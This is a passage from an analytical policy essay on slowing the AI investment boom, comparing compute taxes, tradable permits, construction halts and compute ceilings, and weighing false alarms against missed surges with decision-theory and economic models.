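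The scheme would do little to restrain runaway investment. The allocation formula has no overall limit, so a company that did ten times as much computation would later be entitled to ten times as many permits. And since training needs no permits, a developer could avoid buying them by moving chips from serving customers to training.

Permits are also part of "Plan A", a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* for delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments would limit how fast companies could deploy new compute and robots, auction permits for the limited capacity, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. The permits would affect investment directly, because a company would have to win one before it could use more chips.

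Plan A would also make AI research public. In Gan's model, companies that published every finding immediately would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule, because none could get ahead. Real companies would probably publish late or keep some results secret, which would bring back part of the race.

Neither permit system has become law. Both would also be flawed as ways to prevent dangerous models, because trading can concentrate compute. If ten developers each held permits for 10²⁶ FLOP of training, one could buy the others' permits and train a single model with 10²⁷ FLOP. A government worried about the largest models would also need to limit the compute used in each training run.

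### Withdrawing existing tax breaks

Before taxing compute, a government could stop subsidising it. Many US states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Texas's state rate is 6.25%, so the exemption is worth about $350 million on the computing equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, and the owner benefits again whenever it replaces the chips. Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions to them, and most Texas state senators back repealing the state's exemption.

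The federal tax break, an extreme form of accelerated depreciation, comes from a 2025 law that lets a US company deduct the full cost of new servers from its taxable profit in the year it starts using them, instead of over several years. With a corporate tax rate of 21%, deducting $5.6 billion of equipment this way saves $1.18 billion in tax in the first year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save the same total, but only $235 million in the first year. At an interest rate of 10%, the delay would cost the owner the equivalent of about $195 million, or 2.4% of the cost of the campus.

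That would hardly make the campus unprofitable, but it could have a much larger effect on cash. If hyperscalers spent $700 billion in a year and 68% of it went on computing equipment, slower deductions would cost them up to $80 billion in cash that year, more than their recent free cash flow. The actual loss would be smaller, because some of the equipment is abroad and a company needs enough taxable profit to use the deductions. It would also shrink over the following years as the companies claimed the remaining deductions, unless their spending kept growing. So a change in depreciation rules would mostly affect companies whose investment was accelerating, which is what a policy against runaway investment should do.

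### When a cap beats a tax

A government that sets a tax knows what each unit of compute will cost but not how much companies will use. With a cap, it knows how much they will use but not what the limit will cost them. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974 which mistake is worse:

Advantage of a tax over a cap = σ²(c − h) ÷ 2c²

σ² measures the government's uncertainty about how much companies value compute. c is how quickly the value of another unit falls as they use more, and h is how quickly the harm from another unit rises. A tax is better if c is greater than h, and a cap is better if h is greater.

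Suppose a government expects companies to use 60 units of compute at a tax of $40 per unit. Demand is stronger than expected, and they use 80. If every unit does $40 of harm, 80 is the right amount, and a cap of 60 would have blocked 20 units that were worth more than the harm they did.

Now suppose that each unit beyond 60 does $4 more harm than the one before and is worth $1 less to companies. The best amount is then 64 units. A cap of 60 is 4 units too low, while the tax lets companies use 16 units too many. The tax's error is four times as large, and losses grow with the square of the error, so the loss is 16 times as large under the tax as under the cap.

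A tax therefore suits harms that rise gradually, such as higher prices for memory chips, or spending that only takes business from rivals. A cap suits a harm that rises steeply beyond some point, such as a grid running out of power. If models become dangerous above a certain amount of training, that would also be a reason for a cap if the amount were known, but it isn't. If the danger could begin anywhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, the expected harm rises much more slowly, and the case for a cap is weaker.

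Uncertainty about the danger does not by itself favour either policy, because Weitzman's formula includes only the uncertainty about what compute is worth to companies. But for AI, the danger and the value of compute are probably linked. A breakthrough that made models far more capable would make compute more valuable to developers, and might also make their models more dangerous. Under a fixed tax, developers would respond by buying more compute just when the risk had increased. Under a cap, the total amount of compute would stay limited and the permit price would rise instead. People who are mainly worried about dangerous models therefore have a good reason to prefer a cap.

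A cap also works better when chip prices fall, because the number of permits stays the same. Like a ceiling on each run, it doesn't account for better training methods, which get more capability from the same compute. A government could combine the two policies by issuing a fixed number of permits and selling extra ones at a high set price, which would limit the cost of a cap that turned out to be too strict.

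### Companies that can move or pay

Companies could respond to either a tax or a cap by building abroad. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, 2026) note that capital moves much more easily than workers, so taxing it would often require international cooperation. Irwin, Wu and Barez (*Position*, 2026) favour token taxes partly because a government can collect them where customers use AI, wherever the chips are. Such a tax protects revenue but leaves most training untaxed.

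Moving a data centre project can delay it, which is expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that losing typical state tax incentives would cost a US data centre about 60% as much as a one-year delay. If the cost of a delay is proportional to its length, moving to keep the incentives makes sense only if it delays the site by less than about seven months. Even doubling electricity prices would cost less than a one-year delay. These estimates suggest that a modest tax would drive away fewer projects than its opponents fear, but would also restrain companies less than a long wait for a grid connection.

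Critics also object that the richest companies would simply pay. This is a serious problem for a tax, because a hyperscaler can absorb a cost that would ruin a smaller developer, and competition for leadership could make even a high tax worth paying. Under a cap, rich companies could outbid the others for permits, but they couldn't increase the total. Bornstein and Bedi hope that small companies would earn money by selling spare permits, but that would happen only if the small companies were more efficient than the large ones. Bornstein and Bedi themselves report that a large company, Google, cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold.

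PYMNTS reports the broader criticism that a compute tax is too blunt. A tax on chips would indeed cost a hospital's research group as much per chip as a developer training a frontier model. The government could exempt small users, but developers might then split their purchases among several companies to qualify.

### Revenue that depends on the boom

A 20% tax on $730 billion of capital expenditure would raise $146 billion a year if all of it were taxable and companies did not cut back. Spending this money on jobs or dividends would give millions of people a reason to want the boom to continue. Drivers in Loudoun County already benefit from the boom through a lower car tax. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wants the proceeds of an AI tax to go directly to ordinary people, according to PYMNTS. Direct payments would make people's stake in the boom very visible to them.

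Faivre and Cen see an AI tax as a steady source of money for regulators, but the revenue would be steady only if the tax base were steady. US telecom investment fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2002, and a regulator that relied on a tax on that investment would have lost most of its budget. It might also have hesitated to restrain the companies whose taxes funded it.

How long the revenue would last depends on what is taxed. Growiec and colleagues expect that if AI eventually replaced human work, most income would go to the owners of scarce hardware such as chips and robots, and a token tax would raise very little. A hardware tax would continue to raise revenue, but it would make governments depend even more on the amount of compute in use. They could reduce this dependence by paying the proceeds into a fund and spending only its investment returns, so that a fall in compute spending would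 not immediately force them to cut benefits or raise other taxes.

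## What false alarms and missed surges cost

A government will rarely know whether a surge in AI investment is harmful before it has to decide whether to slow it. It can act and turn out to be wrong, or wait and turn out to be wrong, and the two mistakes seldom cost the same. Decision theory has a simple rule for weighing them. Let C be the cost of slowing investment needlessly. Let B be the loss that a government avoids by slowing a harmful surge, after subtracting what the slowdown itself costs. If p is the probability that the surge is harmful, acting pays on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or:

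p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B equals C, the government should act when harm is more likely than not. If B is nine times C, a probability just over 10% is enough.

### How far to trust an alarm

The probability p that an alarm is right is usually much lower than the accuracy of the signal. Suppose a harmful surge is under way 10% of the time, and a signal detects 80% of harmful surges but gives a false alarm 20% of the time when there is none. If a government checks the signal 1,000 times, 100 checks will fall during a harmful surge and produce 80 correct alarms. The other 900 will produce 180 false alarms. Only 80 of the 260 alarms, or 31%, are right.

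That is enough to justify acting if B is three times C, because the rule then requires 25%. If B is only twice C, the rule requires 33% and the government should ignore the alarm. Suppose each needless slowdown costs $1 billion and each justified one saves $3 billion. Acting on every alarm then saves $240 billion and wastes $180 billion. If a justified slowdown saves only $2 billion, acting on every alarm saves $160 billion and still wastes $180 billion.

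The signal will also give no alarm 740 times, and in 20 of those cases (2.7%) it will have missed a surge. A government should therefore act even without an alarm if B is more than 36 times C, and should not act even with one if B is less than 2.25 times C. The signal is useful only between those ratios. This helps explain why people who fear a catastrophe from AI models often ask for a ceiling now and show little interest in better indicators.

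How often an alarm is right depends as much on how common harmful surges are as on how good the signal is. The same alarm would be right 17% of the time if harmful surges were under way 5% of the time, and half the time if they were under way 20% of the time.

### How central banks score warning signals

Economists have studied this problem for decades because central banks want early warning of financial crises. In the late 1990s, Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart examined 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises in 20 countries. For each indicator, such as exports or share prices, they chose a level that would count as an alarm and checked whether a crisis followed within a set period. They scored the indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio:

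Noise-to-signal ratio = share of calm periods with an alarm ÷ share of pre-crisis periods with an alarm

The signal in the example has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds of a harmful surge by this ratio gives the odds after an alarm. With a base rate of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9 before an alarm and 4 to 9 after it, which is a probability of about 31%.

The ratio doesn't account for how many crises a signal misses. A stricter signal that caught only 20% of harmful surges and misfired 2% of the time would have a much better ratio, 0.1, and its alarms would be right 53% of the time, even though it would miss four out of five harmful surges.

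Lucia Alessi and Carsten Detken, two economists at the European Central Bank, therefore used a measure that depends on how much a policymaker minds each mistake. If θ is the weight on missed crises, then:

Loss = θ × share of crises missed + (1 − θ) × share of calm periods with an alarm

Usefulness = the smaller of θ and 1 − θ, minus the loss

If a government ignored the signal and chose the better of always acting or never acting, its loss would be the smaller of θ and 1 − θ. With equal weights, the original signal has a usefulness of 0.3 and the stricter one only 0.09.

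The weight θ has to reflect how rare harmful surges are as well as how much harm they do. With a base rate of 10%, θ is 0.25 if B is three times C, and the original signal has a usefulness of 0.05. If B is only twice C, θ falls to about 0.18 and the usefulness is slightly negative. Under the decision rule, too, the signal is worth using in the first case but not in the second.

### One boom is not enough data

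Kaminsky and Reinhart studied 102 crises, but there has been only one AI investment boom, and its outcome is still unknown. Data from several countries would add little, because the same few companies and chip suppliers are driving the boom everywhere.

An official could learn very little about a signal's reliability from even five past surges. Suppose a signal caught four of the five and misfired in four of 20 calm periods. The estimated rates would be 80% and 20%, as in the example, but the 95% confidence intervals would run from 28% to 99% for surges caught and from 6% to 44% for misfires. With a base rate of 10%, an alarm could be right anywhere from 7% of the time, using the worst ends of both intervals, to 66%, using the best ends.

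Researchers can draw on past booms in railways, telecoms and other industries, as studies of share price run-ups do. Those cases are a reasonable guide to the risk that spending will outrun revenue, but not to the risk of dangerous models, because no earlier boom produced anything comparable. If a government slows investment after an alarm and no harm follows, it also can't easily tell whether it prevented the harm or the alarm was false.

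An official therefore has to estimate some of the numbers by judgement. The rule is still useful because it shows which disagreements would change the decision. The probability often matters less than the size of B and C.

### What slower spending would cost

Estimates of how much the American economy depends on AI investment vary widely. According to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, some economists credited AI with as much as 92% of US growth in 2025, while Goldman Sachs now says AI investment made "basically zero" difference. The estimates differ mainly because they treat imported equipment differently. CBS News reports that Capital Economics puts AI investment's contribution to 2025 growth at about 0.3 percentage points.

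In a November discussion with Jared Bernstein and Paul Krugman, Jason Furman estimated that the boom contributed 0.6 to 0.7 points, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. Furman also estimated that about 75% of data centre investment is imported, and Krugman inferred that a fall in spending would mostly hit Taiwan and Korea. A needless slowdown would then cost the United States less than the headlines suggest, but some of the cost would fall on countries that had no say in it. American factories would also bear some of the cost because, as Bernstein notes in The National Memo, data centres account for much of the recent growth in manufacturing jobs.

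The loss a government might avoid looks larger. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026) includes a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI's profits or productivity gains, and AI investment and asset prices fall sharply. In this scenario, US output is 1.8% lower and global output 1.1% lower by 2028, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). An IMF official said that even this slump was unlikely to cause a global recession.

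Common Dreams' *'A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario'* reports a December OECD estimate that a crash would lower global growth by about 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028. But the OECD's scenario also includes higher energy prices, so the crash would account for only part of the loss.

The IMF and Capital Economics figures allow a rough test of the rule. If Capital Economics' estimate for a 10% fall in AI spending scales up, a 20% cut would cost about 0.2%. If the cut costs the same whether or not it was needed, the rule simplifies to acting when the probability of a crash exceeds the cost of the cut divided by the loss it prevents.

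| Effect of a 20% cut in AI spending | Cost of the cut (US output) | Crash loss prevented (US output) | Act if a crash is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents the whole crash | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11% |
| Prevents a quarter of the damage | 0.2% | 0.45% | 44% |
| Prevents the crash but causes a 20% fall in the S&P 500 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 67% |

An alarm that is right 31% of the time would justify the cut only in the first case. The third case is a serious possibility, because investors who see a government restricting AI may sell before the restriction affects building. Most of the cost of a false alarm would then come from falling share prices, as it would in an ordinary crash. A rise in interest rates would cost even more because, as in 1928–29, it would also slow businesses that had nothing to do with the boom.

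The cost of waiting may be higher than the IMF's figure. Krugman expects that if the boom collapsed within two years, the White House and Congress would fail to agree on a rescue. Furman fears that companies would use a recession to make AI-related layoffs permanent. But he also points out that stock market crashes alone rarely cause recessions, and he distrusts his own ability to spot a bubble because he called Tesla one in 2017.

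Capital Economics also expects some slowdown in data centre construction whatever governments do, because it thinks AI companies are very unlikely to reach the $2 trillion in revenue that would justify the current pace. If so, false alarms and missed surges would both do less harm. A needless restriction would partly replace cuts that companies would have made anyway, and construction would slow somewhat even if a government did nothing.

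### The case for investing more

These estimates mostly count what AI investment adds to the economy during the buildout and leave out any later gains from the AI itself, which could be far larger. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models those later gains. Investment buys chips and research, which increase the supply of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). More effective compute lets AI take over more tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. In the model, a hypothetical planner chooses the investment path that gives people the most consumption over time.

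Because of this feedback, slowing investment early can cost a great deal later. If advanced AI would raise US growth from 2% to 10% a year, for example, delaying it by one year would leave the $31 trillion economy about $2.5 trillion smaller at the end of that year. That is about 40 times the $62 billion cost of a 20% cut in the earlier calculation. Someone who expects such growth will need a much higher probability of harm before agreeing to slow investment.

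*GATE* also has an optional module for the benefits that research brings to people who didn't pay for it. A planner who overlooks some of those benefits invests too little in AI. The argument for a tax is the opposite, that companies invest too much because they ignore their rivals' losses. *GATE* can't show which effect is stronger, because it models a single planner rather than competing companies. Its planner also maximises consumption and gives no weight to the risk of a catastrophe. Its creators expect investment to be lower and more gradual when the model allows for uncertainty about what AI will be able to do.

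### How slower compute would delay AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI abilities would arrive if compute grew more slowly. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate.

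They assume that a model's ability depends on its training compute and its algorithms, and that developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. A slowdown in compute therefore reduces ability twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. Under these assumptions:

Future growth of time horizon = future growth of compute × (past growth of time horizon ÷ past growth of compute)

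If the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In their projection, a model that can do one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer for the 80% milestone because more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown.

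A policy could have a similar but smaller effect. If construction pauses reduced a developer's compute growth from 3.4-fold to 2.7-fold a year, its time horizon would grow about 19% more slowly. An ability that was three years away would take about eight months longer if the slower growth lasted the whole time.

The evidence for the formula is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with the same algorithms at several sizes. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, though the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. The formula also assumes that progress is limited by a shortage of compute rather than of researchers. If AI systems could improve algorithms without many more experiments, slower growth in compute would delay progress much less.

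The baseline is already out of date, too. METR's measure rose roughly twelvefold in the year to February 2026, doubling every three to four months. At that pace, models would succeed at one-month tasks half the time by the spring of 2027. The proportional relationship may still hold, but the forecast's dates are probably too late.

Someone who is afraid of dangerous models would count eight more months of delay as a benefit (B), while someone who expects large gains from automation would count them as a cost (C). The delay is longer for reliable models, which is a problem for both. A business usually needs a system that works nearly every time, whereas an attacker may need only one success in several attempts. Slower compute might therefore hold back useful work more than some kinds of misuse.

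### Delay and the risk of catastrophe

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a delay would have to achieve to be worthwhile. In the paper's model, as in Gan's model of racing companies, reaching AI that outperforms top human experts takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control. A developer divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The safety research produces knowledge that reduces the risk from every later AI model.

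Part of the risk comes from operating a model and grows with every month of use. The rest comes from each step to a stronger model and is the same however slowly the developer takes that step. Slowing down therefore reduces the total risk only if the developer learns something useful about safety in the extra time.

In the alternatives to full speed, the developer first stops improving its models and puts all its compute into safety research, then resumes development at the original pace:

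| Policy | Probability of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None |
| 7.5 months of safety research first | 8% | 4.1% |
| 12 months first, then all spare compute for safety | 2% | 13% |

These figures illustrate the trade-off rather than estimate it, because Gan set the productivity of safety research, the 18 months and the 75% to match judgements by the AI Futures Project. The cost is also larger than the five-year figures suggest. Over the first two years, customers lose about half the value of their services under the cheaper policy and all of it under the stricter one.

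Even so, the decision hardly depends on whether the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. If it is, the cheaper policy is worthwhile as long as a catastrophe would be worse than losing about four months of AI services. If the probability is only 5%, Gan's equations imply that the policy cuts it to about 0.3%. The policy is then worthwhile as long as a catastrophe would be worse than losing about four years of services, and almost everyone would think it was.

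The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it achieves nothing, a rule that limits the share of compute for capability research raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer operating dangerous models. B would then be negative, and no alarm could justify the rule. Gan also assumes that a rival would catch up if development fell more than 12 months behind. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can guarantee both that deadline and the model's limit on monthly risk. A government that fears dangerous models might therefore learn more from measuring whether safety research works than from improving its estimate of the danger.

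### Chips stored up during a pause

A common objection to pausing training is that factories would keep making chips, and developers could use all of them at once when the pause ended. Research capacity doubles every year in Gan's scenario, as in the model of a pause between countries, so a one-year pause at the start would delay the final milestone by only about five months.

The jump isn't necessarily more dangerous than uninterrupted development. Gan finds that this pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing, because the developer would spend an extra year with a fairly weak model and then less time with each of the dangerous ones. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the risk, because the developer would be waiting with an already dangerous model.

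This result depends on the assumption that a step to a stronger model is equally risky at any speed, which may well be false. If researchers had half as long to test each new model, they would probably miss more problems. If countries agreed to hold back some of their compute and the agreement later ended, progress could become very fast, according to the AI Futures Project.

A government could answer the objection by limiting how fast development resumes. After a one-year pause, a developer in Gan's scenario could follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research and serving customers. But inspectors would have to keep checking how the developer used its chips, and safety research can be hard to distinguish from capability research.

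The objection is also weaker in practice than in the model, where compute grows at a fixed rate regardless of the rules. A chip with a five-year life loses a fifth of that life if it sits idle for a year, so few companies would keep buying chips they couldn't use. The objection applies mainly to a short pause that has a known end date and still lets owners run their chips for customers. A limit on construction or chip purchases would leave companies with unspent money instead of unused chips, and turning that money into working data centres would take time.

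### Comparing the instruments

A policy that takes effect late prevents less harm, so justifying it requires a higher probability of harm. Suppose a restriction costs $1 billion and would prevent a $4 billion loss if it took effect immediately. The government should act if the probability of harm is above 25%. If half the loss has already happened by the time the restriction takes effect, it prevents only $2 billion and the required probability rises to 50%.

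A government can act on a lower probability of harm when it uses an instrument that it can apply early and undo cheaply. Suppose a grid shortage would cost $500 million. Keeping a finished 200-megawatt campus idle for three months wastes about $280 million, so doing so would be justified only if the shortage were more than 56% likely. If refusing the same campus at the application stage cost $10 million, a probability above 2% would be enough.

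The table applies these considerations to the instruments. The last three columns give the more likely mistake for each fear, counting needless restraint as a false alarm. The entries are judgements based on the cases, because nobody has measured the error rates.

| Instrument | Trigger | Delay | Reversibility | Spending outruns revenue | Models outrun safety work | AI strains power and other resources |
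|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and permit counts | Fast growth at known sites | Warn months before a site opens | Full; they restrict nothing | False alarm | False alarm | Missed surge |
| Reporting of training runs | 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP per model | Reports come after the chips are in place | Easy | Missed surge | Missed surge | Missed surge |
| Bubble tests | Explosive share prices, or too little revenue | Can warn years too early | Full; they restrict nothing | False alarm | Missed surge | Missed surge |
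| Bank capital rules | Fast growth in lending | A year or more | Easy; banks can use the capital in a crash | Missed surge | Missed surge | Missed surge |
| Grid connection limits | Too little spare power | None for finished sites, years for new ones | Cheap at the application stage, costly at the last step | Missed surge | Missed surge | False alarm |
| National construction halt | None; starts when the law passes | None for building, longer for training | Hard; needs new laws | False alarm | Missed surge at first | False alarm |
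| Compute ceiling | A fixed amount of compute per run | None for new runs | Easy in law, but stored chips may cause a jump | Missed surge | False alarm at first, missed surge as methods improve | Missed surge |
| Tax on chips | Each purchase | Until the next orders | Easy at first, harder once budgets rely on the revenue | Missed surge | Missed surge | Missed surge |
| Tradable permits under a fixed cap | Total compute in use | Until the permit system is running | Easy; the government can issue more permits | False alarm | Missed surge if one developer buys most permits | False alarm |
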